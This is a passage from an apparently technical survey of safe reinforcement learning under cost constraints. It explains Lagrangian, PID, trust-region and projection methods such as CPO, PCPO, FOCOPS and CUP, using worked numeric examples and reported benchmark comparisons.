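5. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy with this combined advantage, and both critics train on the new data.

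Suppose an action raises expected return by 1 and expected cost by 4. Its combined advantage is 0.17 at λ = 0.2, so PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 0.3 it is −0.15, so PPO makes the action less likely. TRPO-Lagrangian differs only in the last step, where it searches for the best policy within TRPO's trust region.

The division by 1 + λ comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). It makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1 without changing the best policy for each λ. Otherwise, a large λ can cause updates big enough to destabilise learning.

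The designer still has to choose a starting value and a learning rate for λ. OmniSafe warns that the agent may earn little reward if either is too large and may violate the constraint if either is too small. Unlike the weight of a fixed penalty, these settings affect how the agent learns but do not define its objective.

### Why λ and the policy chase each other

A robot again has two routes, now with different returns and costs. The short route has a return of 20 and a cost of 50, the long route has a return of 10 and a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 25. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected return is 10 + 10p and its expected cost is 50p. The limit allows p up to 0.5, so the best feasible policy takes each route half the time, with an expected return of 15 and an expected cost of 25.

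For a given λ, the short route scores 20 − 50λ and the long route scores 10. They tie at λ = 0.2, where D reaches its minimum of 15, which equals the best feasible return. The dual problem thus gives the right weight and value. But as with a fixed penalty, every mixture of the routes scores the same at this λ, and at any other λ one route scores strictly higher.

Suppose a learner starts from λ = 0 with η = 0.0024 and finds the best route for the current λ in every round. Each round then moves λ by 0.06. The learner takes the short route for four rounds, until λ reaches 0.24. It then switches to the long route, which lowers λ to 0.18, and the two routes alternate forever. Over the alternating rounds, the average return is 15 and the average cost is 25, as desired. But every individual policy either has twice the allowed cost or earns a third less than it could. A smaller η shrinks the steps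 in λ but doesn't stop the alternation.

A neural network changes more gradually, which makes the swings slower and often larger. λ rises while cost is above the limit of 25, and once λ passes 0.2 the policy begins to shift towards the long route. λ peaks when cost has fallen to 25, so the policy keeps shifting and cost drops well below the limit, until λ is back down to 0.2. λ therefore lags cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag in a simulated four-legged robot whose cost oscillated throughout training.

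They trace the oscillation to an equation that John Platt and Alan Barr derived in 1988 for neural networks with constraints. The equation describes an oscillator whose damping comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the route example, return and cost are both linear in p, so there is no damping and the oscillation never dies out.

### What the duality result guarantees

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D and the best feasible return, and it can be large. If the robot had to commit to one route for good, the best feasible return would be 10 while the lowest D stayed at 15, a gap of 5. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and the policy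 may assign any probabilities to actions.

The proof uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. Given two policies, some policy achieves any chosen weighted average of their shares, and its return and cost are the same weighted averages of theirs. The return-cost frontier is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch it from above at any limit, and the slope of that line is the right λ. Slater's condition fails at d = 0 because no policy has a negative cost, so zero limits need separate treatment.

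In practice, policies are neural networks, which cannot represent every possible policy. If a network can come within ε of any policy's action probabilities, the resulting error is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). Paternain and colleagues concede that common networks do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action. For example, a network of this kind that steers a car gives a single bell curve over steering angles, so at a fork in the road it cannot split its choices between left and right without often driving straight ahead.

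They also bound the number of λ updates needed to bring D(λ) close to the best feasible return, provided the learner nearly maximises L for each λ. This theorem concerns only the value D(λ), so the last policy may still be infeasible. In the route example, a policy that always takes the short route attains D(0.2) exactly, since 20 − 0.2 × (50 − 25) = 15, but its cost of 50 is double the limit of 25.

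Two years later, the same four researchers addressed this weakness in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), which gives an example with three locations. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer locations and otherwise as much as possible at the central one. Choosing at random between the two permitted moves solves the problem. Each outer location has its own weight λ, which sets the reward for time spent there. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the centre. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that location and stays there. If both equal 1, all policies tie. In training, no single policy met the requirements, although the average of the policies over time did. A gradient-based learner was also slow to switch policies. One weight passed 1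 after about 382,000 rounds, and the policy changed about 8,000 rounds later.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this average is feasible with probability one if λ keeps updating while the agent acts, and that the return is close to the best possible. They therefore train a policy that takes λ as an input and continue to update λ after deployment. In a simulated task with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met the required shares of time. Another remedy is to store the policies from training and pick one at random for each episode, but storing every network is impractical. Both remedies keep only the average cost within its limit.

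The last policy can also converge by itself if only one policy is best at the right λ. A bonus for randomness, common in reinforcement learning, can make the best policy unique. With a bonus equal to the entropy of the route choice, λ = 0.19 gives p = 0.62 and λ = 0.21 gives p = 0.38, so the policy passes smoothly through the even mixture instead of jumping over it. In less symmetrical problems, the bonus also shifts the solution somewhat from the original optimum.

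### A slow multiplier

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm, RCPO, that updates the policy faster than λ. The policy can then nearly adapt to one penalty before the penalty changes much. The critic learns faster still, which makes three time scales in all. The proof requires step sizes that shrink over time under these conditions:

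- The steps of the policy and of λ each add up to infinity, so that learning cannot stall early.
- Their squares add up to a finite number, so that noise averages out.
- The ratio of λ's step to the policy's step goes to zero.

Steps of 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy in round k meet all three conditions.

RCPO then converges to a feasible policy if gradient descent on cost never gets stuck above the limit. For a robot with a limit on motor torque, Tessler and colleagues note that this condition holds if gradient descent can always reach the policy that applies no torque. That policy is feasible but does nothing, so the theorem guarantees feasibility, but the return may be trivial. Updating λ slowly also doesn't help much in the route example. The best policy jumps from one route to the other at λ = 0.2 instead of changing gradually, so slower updates mainly lengthen each swing.

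"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tested RCPO on six simulated robots that had to keep average torque below 25%, and compared it with fixed penalty weights of 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Learning the weight helped on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. A fixed weight of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8%, and a weight of 0.1 cut it to 13.9% but reduced return to −0.4. RCPO reached a return of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit. Only three of the six RCPO policies were strictly below 25%. On Walker2d, another robot, training without any penalty already gave 24.6% torque and a return of 3,364. RCPO ended at 25.2% torque and a return of 592, so the penalty reduced return by more than 80% without lowering torque.

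A λ that changes slowly also takes a long time to become large enough, and Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

### A multiplier that reacts to the present and the trend

The standard update adds up past violations, so λ is a record of the past. Control engineers know this as integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel replaced it with the PID controller that engineers use in thermostats and many other devices, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

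λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, C − C_previous))

The integral term I adds C − d in each round and stays at or above zero. It removes persistent violations, because λ keeps growing until cost falls to the limit. The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation and disappears once cost is back at the limit. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even below the limit. It ignores falling cost, so it doesn't slow a return to safety.

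The table shows how the terms work for d = 25 when all three coefficients are 0.01 and the previous round had a cost of 10.

| Cost in this round | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | λ with PID | λ with integral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

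PID control starts to penalise cost before the first violation, and its λ at the peak is more than twice as high as under integral control. Once cost is below the limit again, λ falls by 0.35 under PID control and by 0.05 under integral control, so the policy is less likely to become too cautious with PID. The proportional term adds friction to the oscillator equation, which return and cost do not provide in the route example.

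Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added the controller to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' benchmark suite of robot tasks. On four tasks, they varied K_I over a wide range and averaged four runs per setting. The proportional term reduced total violation during training on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. Without a proportional term, a very high K_I also removed oscillations, but it made λ jump between extremes and reduced returns. In one example, where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot in cost.

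They also corrected for the scale of rewards. If every reward is ten times as large, the right λ is also ten times as large, and λ takes much longer to reach it at the same learning rate. They therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient in each update. On PointGoal1, learning was then nearly identical whether they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

### Penalties that bend at the limit

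Another way to stop the chase is to change the penalty's shape so that the even mixture becomes the single best policy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this with P3O, which penalises only the part of average cost above the limit:

maximise R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d)

In the route example, the score rises with p until p reaches 0.5. Beyond that, each percentage point of short-route use adds 0.1 to the return and 0.5κ to the penalty, so for any κ above 0.2 the score peaks at the even mixture. P3O's score can peak at a mixture because P3O penalises the average over episodes, and a reward for individual steps cannot express that penalty.

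Zhang, Shen and their co-authors prove that a finite κ gives the exact solution if it is at least as large as the right λ, although in the route example κ = 0.2 still leaves a tie. By contrast, a purely quadratic penalty or a logarithmic barrier becomes exact only as the penalty goes to infinity. *CSPO* (2026) restates the finite-κ result and adds that P3O reduces to ordinary policy optimisation when the policy satisfies the constraint.

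P3O applies PPO's clipping to both reward and cost, and estimates both from data that the old policy collected. The penalty weight κ must exceed an unknown threshold, but preferably not by much, because the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ. P3O either raises κ gradually up to a ceiling or brings all advantages to a common scale so that one κ can be used for several tasks. If that shared κ is too small for a task, the penalty never outweighs the extra reward and the policy violates the cost limit.

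The augmented Lagrangian keeps a learned λ and adds a quadratic penalty. When the cost C is near the limit d, the effective weight on cost is λ + ρ(C − d), where ρ is a constant, so the weight responds immediately to a violation, as the proportional term in PID does. In the route example with λ = 0.2, only the even mixture now maximises the objective. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at the right λ, adding the quadratic penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The paper combines the method with diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise and can represent distributions with two separate peaks, such as left and right at a fork.

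In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same quadratic term for constraints that must hold in every state. A neural network supplies a separate λ for each state, and an overshoot in one state can spread to similar states. They prefer the quadratic term to PID, which they say adds settings, lacks theoretical guarantees and often fails to beat plain gradient updates. A later section covers Spoor and colleagues' comparison of gradient and PID updates across cost limits, which is directly relevant to that last claim.

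### What the 2026 update rules change

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from control engineering. It changes PID in two ways. First, the target starts at the policy's current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit d, so λ doesn't shoot up at the beginning, when the policy is far from safe. For example, if cost starts at 75 without a trend, d is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1, the target is about 62 after 10 rounds and 27 after 50. Second, an observer uses recent costs to estimate how strongly everything other than λ is pushing cost up or down, and λ compensates for it.

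With a constant target, the ADRC formula is exactly a PID controller whose three coefficients depend on two chosen settings and the observer's speed. The new elements are therefore the moving target and the rule that sets the observer's speed from the observed costs. Both appear to matter in an ablation on RacecarGoal, where a simulated race car drives to goals past hazards. With the full method, 33% of training episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 65% without the moving target, 54% without the observer-speed rule and 79% with PID.

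The main tests covered three robots on four tasks each, with four base algorithms, five seeds and a limit of 25. For PPO on four of the twelve robot-task combinations, the following shares of training episodes exceeded the limit:

| Task | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC | Average cost with ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 18.9 |
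| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 29.4 |

ADRC reduced violations, but average cost during training stayed above the limit on three of these tasks. The paper's headline figure of up to 74% fewer violations matches one tuned setting on RacecarGoal, where the violation rate fell from 79.3% to 20.4%. With default settings and five seeds, the reduction on that task was 35%. The benefit also depends on the base algorithm. With DDPG and TD3, which reuse old experience, about 99% of CarButton episodes exceeded the limit under both PID and ADRC.

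Structural dual adaptation, from Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, abandons step-by-step updates of λ. It computes λ afresh from each batch of episodes by minimising

τ log(mean of exp((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − C̄) + λ²/(2β)

R and C are the return and cost of each episode, C̄ is the batch's average cost, and τ and β are settings. The first term gives more weight to episodes with high penalised returns, so λ depends most on the cost of behaviour that the learner is likely to reinforce. The last term makes λ change smoothly. If all episodes have the same cost C, then λ = β(2C − d) whenever this is positive, so the penalty starts once the cost exceeds half the limit d. With d = 25 and the default β = 0.1, a cost of 20 already gives λ = 1.5.

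This early start creates a safety margin that can be too wide. In the route example, the learner can settle on a mixture only at λ = 0.2, where the routes tie. With the default settings, λ equals 0.2 when the average cost is 13.5, so the learner earns 12.7 instead of 15. Yu and colleagues prove that the method can reach the exact optimum if β has the right value, here 0.008. But that value depends on the right λ, which Lagrangian methods are supposed to find. Their convergence proof also covers only small problems where the policy is a table of action probabilities, not a neural network.

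They tested the rule with PPO on HASARD, a suite of six camera-image tasks, each with three difficulty levels. The following counts are based on the average costs they reported.

| Method | Settings within the limit (of 18) | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 95% |
| PPO with PID | 9 | 5% |
| P3O | 10 | 757% |
| Structural dual adaptation | 18 | none |

PID targets the limit itself, so small misses on either side are expected. A slightly lower target would probably have brought most of its results within the limit. P3O's largest overshoots of the limit were all on one task, Precipice Plunge, which is consistent with κ being too small for that task.

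Structural dual adaptation also had a higher return than PID in 17 of the 18 settings, but this comparison is less reliable because the results for the other methods came from archived runs, while the new method had five new runs. At the easiest level of Armament Burden, structural dual adaptation earned 19.5, compared with 9.7 for unconstrained PPO. A well-trained unconstrained learner would have scored at least as high as the constrained one, so some of the advantage must come from differences in learning rather than better enforcement of the limit.

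Tests on simulated walking and running robots with a cost limit of 25 give firmer evidence on enforcement, because Yu, Song and their co-authors reran PPO-Lagrangian on two of the robots. The share of training updates above the limit fell from 38.7% with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7% with their method on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 41.7% to 13.0% on Walker2d. Final returns were about the same on Ant and slightly higher on Walker2d. Starting to penalise at half the limit does not alone explain the improvement, since a variant that did this without adjusting to the batch's average cost exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. Their method also changed λ about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian did, so keeping costs steady does not require a steady multiplier.

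## Limits on each policy update: trust-region and switching methods

Lagrangian methods bring cost to the limit over many updates, and the policies along the way can exceed it by a wide margin. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy within the limit, or close to it. CPO adds a cost limit to TRPO, which restricts each update to a trust region around the current policy. Before each update, CPO predicts the return and cost of nearby policies. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted return among those that satisfy both the cost limit and the trust region.

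### What CPO solves at each update

CPO has to predict the cost of a policy that has never run. An exact formula exists for the difference in discounted cost between a new policy π and the current policy π_k:

C(π) − C(π_k) = E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ)

A_C is the cost advantage under the current policy, and the average runs over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. CPO has data only from the current policy, so, like TRPO, it averages over the current policy's states instead. This gives a surrogate for the true difference. With the same substitution for reward, the update is:

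maximise E[A_R(s, a)] subject to C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

Solving this exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters is impractical, so CPO simplifies it. Let x be the change in the parameters, g_R and g_C the gradients of predicted return and cost, and v = C(π_k) − d the current violation, which is negative when the policy is feasible. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. CPO treats return and cost as linear in x and the divergence as quadratic:

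maximise g_R·x subject to v + g_C·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The solution is x = H⁻¹(g_R − λg_C)/μ, where λ weights the cost limit and μ weights the trust region. With a single constraint, a formula gives both weights directly. λ has the same role as in Lagrangian methods, but CPO recomputes it from each batch, so λ needs no learning rate and does not lag behind the cost.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, H is the identity matrix, and δ = 0.01. Let g_R = (10, 10) and g_C = (0, 40), so increasing either parameter raises the return, but only increasing the second raises the cost. With a cost limit of 25, the update depends on the current cost as follows.

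| Current cost | Step x | Predicted change in return | Predicted new cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.10, 0.10) | +2.0 | 19 | 0 |
| 23 | (0.13, 0.05) | +1.8 | 25 | 0.16 |
| 27 | (0.13, −0.05) | +0.8 | 25 | 0.34 |
| 35 | (0, −0.14) | −1.4 | 29.3 | none |

At a cost of 27, CPO can still return to the limit and improve the return in the same update. At 35 it can't, because no step inside the trust region lowers cost by more than 5.7, and the problem has no solution. CPO then takes a recovery step, which spends the whole trust region on lowering cost and ignores reward:

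x = −√(2δ/(g_CᵀH⁻¹g_C)) H⁻¹g_C

After the first recovery step, the policy is still 4.3 above the limit, but an ordinary update can now close that gap. CPO therefore needs no second recovery step if the gradients stay the same.

CPO then runs a line search on every proposed update, including recovery steps. It evaluates the surrogates and the divergence on the batch without the linear and quadratic approximations, and shortens the step until the proposal passes. This catches errors from the approximations, but the check still relies on data from the old policy, so the new policy's cost isn't measured directly until it runs.

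### How loose the bound is

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the update problem satisfies

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is 1,400ε. If the new policy's actions add 0.1 to expected cost in the worst state, the bound allows a cost of 165 under a limit of 25. When each unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so at this limit the bound rules out no policy once ε exceeds 0.054. Reducing the possible excess to 1 at ε = 0.1 would take a δ of about 0.0000005, 20,000 times smaller. In the paper's experiments, γ was 0.995, which makes the possible excess 5,600ε, and the limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

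This is a worst case, and the actual excess is usually much smaller, partly because ε shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a particular robot will stay near a limit of 25.

The paper also derives a stricter update, which adds a penalty for divergence to the predicted cost and subtracts a similar penalty from the objective. If the starting policy is feasible, this update would never lower the return or violate the constraint. Achiam and colleagues did not use it, because for γ close to 1 the penalties are so steep that the steps might be very small. The guarantee of feasibility at every update therefore does not apply to CPO, the algorithm they tested. CPO has only the looser bound, which still assumes exact advantages and an exact solution.

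### Where approximation enters

CPO's critics estimate the advantages, so an error in the cost critic changes g_C. If the true cost gradient in the example is (0, 20) instead of the estimated (0, 40), a step meant to lower the cost from 27 to 25 only lowers it to 26. Achiam and colleagues had this problem with their four-legged and humanoid robots. When they set the weight w in generalized advantage estimation to 1 for cost, the estimated cost gradients were much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps, so they lowered w to 0.5.

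Linearising the cost adds another error. When a robot passes close to a hazard, a slight change of course may add no cost while a slightly larger one adds a great deal, and a linear approximation fits this badly.

CPO estimates the current cost from a limited number of episodes. Policy A from the earlier comparison has a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and 0 otherwise. A batch of 20 episodes contains no bad episode 12% of the time, and the estimated cost is then 0, which appears to leave the full 25 units to spare. The original experiments used 50,000 to 100,000 steps per update, or about 50 episodes for the humanoid.

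To leave a margin for such errors, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost, in most tasks, a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. With this term, CPO held cost close to the limit on tasks where robots ran in circles within a narrow safe zone or collected apples among bombs. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot the limit. Most of the learning curves show the cost with the extra term included, since CPO was constraining that total. Without the extra term, CPO came close to satisfying the true constraint but was less reliable.

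### Projecting back onto the limit

CPO's recovery step stops optimizing reward until the policy is nearly feasible again. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) instead used the same procedure whether or not the policy is feasible. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step on reward, then moves to the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit.

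In the example with a current cost of 35, the reward step is (0.10, 0.10) and the projection changes it to (0.10, −0.25). The predicted cost after one update is exactly 25, compared with 29.3 under CPO. However, this step has a divergence of 0.036, more than three times δ, so the linear cost prediction is less reliable. The paper's bound accounts for this by replacing δ with δ + v²/(2g_CᵀH⁻¹g_C), which doubles the possible excess in this example.

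PCPO also has a disadvantage when the policy is feasible. When the policy's cost is 23, PCPO projects (0.10, 0.10) to (0.10, 0.05), which raises the predicted return by 1.5. CPO raises it by 1.8 because it looks for the best step within both limits, while PCPO looks for the policy closest to an unconstrained step.

Yang, Narasimhan and their co-authors report that PCPO had about 3.5 times fewer violations and 15% more reward than earlier methods on four kinds of task, two with robots and two with road traffic. When they measured the distance to the limit in parameter space instead of by KL divergence, PCPO satisfied the constraint more reliably but its reward fluctuated more. Its advantage over CPO has not held up well elsewhere. In the benchmark results of OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, PCPO had a lower return than CPO on all six tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit, although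 both met the limit.

### Solving for the policy before the network

CPO and PCPO both need H⁻¹, which they approximate because the matrix has as many rows as the network has parameters. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid the matrix altogether. Their method, FOCOPS, first ignores the network and asks which action probabilities would solve CPO's update problem. If the current policy is feasible, the answer is

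π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp((A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a))/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the advantages change the policy. Suppose two actions are equally likely, with reward advantages of 1 and −1 and cost advantages of 4 and −4. At τ = 1.5, the first action's probability rises to 79% if λ = 0 and to 57% if λ = 0.2, but falls to 43% if λ = 0.3. FOCOPS then trains the network towards these probabilities by ordinary gradient descent, skipping states where the network has already changed too much.

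The exact solution requires new values of λ and τ for each update, and finding them takes too much computation in large problems. FOCOPS therefore keeps τ fixed and adjusts λ by a multiple of C(π_k) − d, as Lagrangian methods do. This makes the method simple, but it loses CPO's distinguishing feature of computing the multiplier to meet the limit in the next update.

FOCOPS had a higher return than CPO on all six running and swimming tasks, with ten seeds each. With a four-legged robot, for example, it reached 1,830 against CPO's 1,406. Its average cost exceeded the limit on two tasks, by at most 3%, while CPO's stayed below the limit on all six. Part of FOCOPS's advantage may come from using more of the allowed cost, but on most tasks a small difference in cost accompanied a large difference in return.

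*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUP. Like PCPO, CUP takes a reward step and then a projection step, but it performs both by gradient descent on the network, without H⁻¹ or a linear approximation of cost. The projection step uses a multiplier that rises while cost is above the limit.

The paper proves a version of CPO's bound for generalized advantage estimates, which earlier methods used without such a proof. But when w is above 0, the new bound grows with the number of possible states. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many, so the bound gives it no finite guarantee. In experiments with ten seeds, CUP's average cost was within the limit on all five tasks, while CPO's exceeded it on three and PCPO's on four. CUP also had the highest return on four of the tasks, and on the fifth, the methods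 with higher returns were far over the cost limit.

### A barrier or a switch

C-TRPO, which Milosevic, Müller and Scherf proposed in 2024, changes the shape of the trust region. It adds a term to the KL divergence that grows without limit as a policy's predicted cost approaches d, so the trust region around a feasible policy contains only policies that it predicts to be feasible. With a logarithmic barrier, for example, the added term is

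β(u − 1 − ln u)

where u is the share of the remaining cost budget that the update leaves unused. At β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can use at most about 13% of the budget that remains. A policy with a cost of 15 under a limit of 25 can thus raise its cost by about 1.3, and a policy with a cost of 24 by only 0.13. CPO would let both go straight to the limit if the rest of the trust region allowed it.

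The slower approach makes estimation errors less likely to push a policy over the limit, but it can hold back learning. It doesn't help at d = 0, where there is no budget to divide up. This may be one reason C-TRPO earned almost no reward on Wagner and colleagues' hopping task, where they aim for zero cost. A policy already over the limit lies outside the barrier, so C-TRPO still needs recovery steps.

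CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan proposed in 2021, targets either reward or cost alone in each update, without a multiplier or a joint problem. Before each update, it compares the estimated cost with the limit plus a small tolerance. The update lowers cost if the estimate is above that threshold and improves reward otherwise.

In the earlier example with a short and a long route, suppose each update changes the probability of the short route by 0.04 and the tolerance is zero. An even mixture of the two routes has a cost of exactly 25. A reward step from there raises the cost to 27, and a cost step brings it back to 25. The policy keeps alternating between these two costs, but smaller steps bring them as close together as desired. The Lagrangian learner in that example kept swinging between costs of 0 and 50.

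For a policy stored as a table, Xu, Liang and Lan proved bounds on the shortfall in return and the excess cost. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, so a hundred times as many updates reduce them tenfold. The result applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check, so individual policies can still exceed the limit during training. CRPO also chooses each update based only on whether one noisy cost estimate passes that check. When policy A produces a batch without a bad episode, CRPO takes a full reward step and gives cost no weight.

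### Feasibility at every update in experiments

A method that keeps every policy feasible must also end with a feasible one, so final results are a minimum test of the claim. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) say that CPO and PCPO have worst-case bounds on violations, while TRPO-Lagrangian has no such guarantee. Their benchmark, *GUARD*, builds its methods on the same TRPO code. The methods with guarantees did not perform better in OmniSafe's results, which cover six speed-limit tasks and eight navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and ten million training steps. The counts and averages below are calculated from the mean cost reported for each task.

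| Method | Speed-limit tasks within the limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 8) | Average cost on navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| PCPO | 6 | 1 | 43 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 | 34 |
| CUP | 6 | 1 | 79 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 | 29 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on all eight navigation tasks, by 60% on average. The method without a guarantee came closer to the limit, and two of its six violations were by 1 unit of cost or less. The averages are noisy, especially for CUP, whose worst result was a cost of 174 with a standard deviation of 164, but noise alone would not explain why CPO exceeded the limit on every task.

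CPO also gained little reward from violating its constraints. On the two easiest navigation tasks, it earned about as much as TRPO-Lagrangian. On the other six, its return was at most 5.1, while unconstrained TRPO earned more than 20 on each.

The difference between the two groups of tasks probably comes from how well a small batch predicts cost. A running robot's speed changes gradually with its policy, and nearly every step provides information about that speed. In navigation, cost depends on where the hazards happen to be and often comes in clusters, so estimates of the cost and its gradient are unreliable. All five methods rely on these estimates, and solving the update problem more exactly can't correct them.

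Results for the same algorithm also vary widely between papers. The FOCOPS and CUP papers report the following average returns and costs for CPO on four shared tasks, with nearly identical cost limits.

| Task | Cost limit | CPO in the FOCOPS paper | CPO in the CUP paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | return 1,406, cost 100 | return 1,030, cost 121 |
| Hopper | 83 | return 1,167, cost 80 | return 876, cost 77 |
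| Swimmer | 24.5 | return 20, cost 24 | return 19, cost 42 |
| Humanoid | 20 | return 3,953, cost 16 | return 327, cost 26 |

CPO is feasible on all four tasks in one paper and on one task in the other. FOCOPS's results also vary, with a return on Humanoid of 4,530 in its own paper and 543 in the CUP paper. Differences in code, settings or training length must explain much of this variation, so CPO's update rule alone does not determine whether its policies are feasible.

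Achiam (2021), CPO's first author, writes in the abstract of his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that experiments in Safety Gym revealed CPO's limits and prompted a different direction, which led to the PID Lagrangian method.

The evidence suggests that limiting each update can keep cost close to the limit for most of training, but not that it keeps the policy feasible at every update. The method can work this well when each batch gives a good estimate of cost and the starting policy is feasible or nearly so, as in the original CPO experiments. On harder tasks, the predicted cost of the next policy is too inaccurate for the method to work.

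### Learning from old data

Larger batches would make the cost estimates steadier, but the methods above collect each batch with the current policy and use it for only one round of updates. CPO used 100,000 steps per policy update for a four-legged robot. Off-policy methods store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, including steps from much older policies. Each step can contribute to many updates, so the agent needs fewer steps in the environment and may cause less harm while learning on real hardware.

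Old episodes do not show the current policy's cost, so an off-policy Lagrangian method usually relies on its cost critic, Q̂_C, and raises λ when the critic's average prediction for the current policy's actions is above d. If the critic underestimates cost by 10, a policy with a true cost of 35 appears to meet a limit of 25 exactly, and λ stops rising. An overestimate of 10 lowers the effective limit to 15 and sacrifices reward. Training the policy can also make the error worse, because it favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

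*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses both this error and the tendency of λ to fall as soon as a policy becomes feasible. For each sampled state, the method uses the cost critic to predict the cost of the action that the policy would take. If the predicted cost is above the limit, the method tries several small random changes to the action and selects one that reduces the predicted excess while staying close to the original. Training then pulls the policy towards the changed action. There is no pull if the original action seems safe or no change helps enough. The method affects only training, so the agent still carries out the original action in the environment.

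To correct the critic, Liu and colleagues compare its average prediction on the batch with the discounted cost measured in recent episodes. If the average prediction is 15 and the measured cost is 25, the method adds 10 to every prediction, raising an action's predicted cost from 18 to 28 and putting it over the limit. Adding the same amount to every prediction can't fix a critic that underestimates cost near hazards and overestimates it elsewhere. The two averages also aren't directly comparable, because stored states come from all parts of an episode and have different amounts of time left. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the correction as a heuristic.

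Adding SGPC to Lagrangian versions of the off-policy algorithms SAC and TD3 reportedly leads to far fewer violations and smaller swings in cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with similar or better returns. The ADRC results with DDPG and TD3 also showed that there is much room for improvement here. But SGPC is not claimed to keep every update feasible, since it identifies safe actions using the same critic whose errors it is meant to correct.

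## Methods that aim for no violations at all

A zero-cost constraint is a limit on expected cost with d = 0, so Lagrangian and trust-region methods can run on it without code changes, but the results are usually poor. According to *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, an agent with a limit close to zero often either stops improving or still causes some harm. A single mistake in a thousand-step episode breaks the constraint, and the total cost doesn't show which action caused it.

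### What goes wrong at a limit of zero

Lagrangian methods lower λ only when cost is below the limit d. Cost can't be negative, so when d = 0, λ can never fall. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, 20 early rounds at a cost of 50 raise λ from 0 to 10. The combined advantage then gives reward a weight of 1/11, which can't increase even if the policy later becomes safe. Wagner and colleagues point out that performance therefore depends heavily on the starting value of λ. The agent may behave unsafely if this value is too small, or remain too cautious for the rest of training if it is too large. PID control only partly helps, because its integral term can't fall either.

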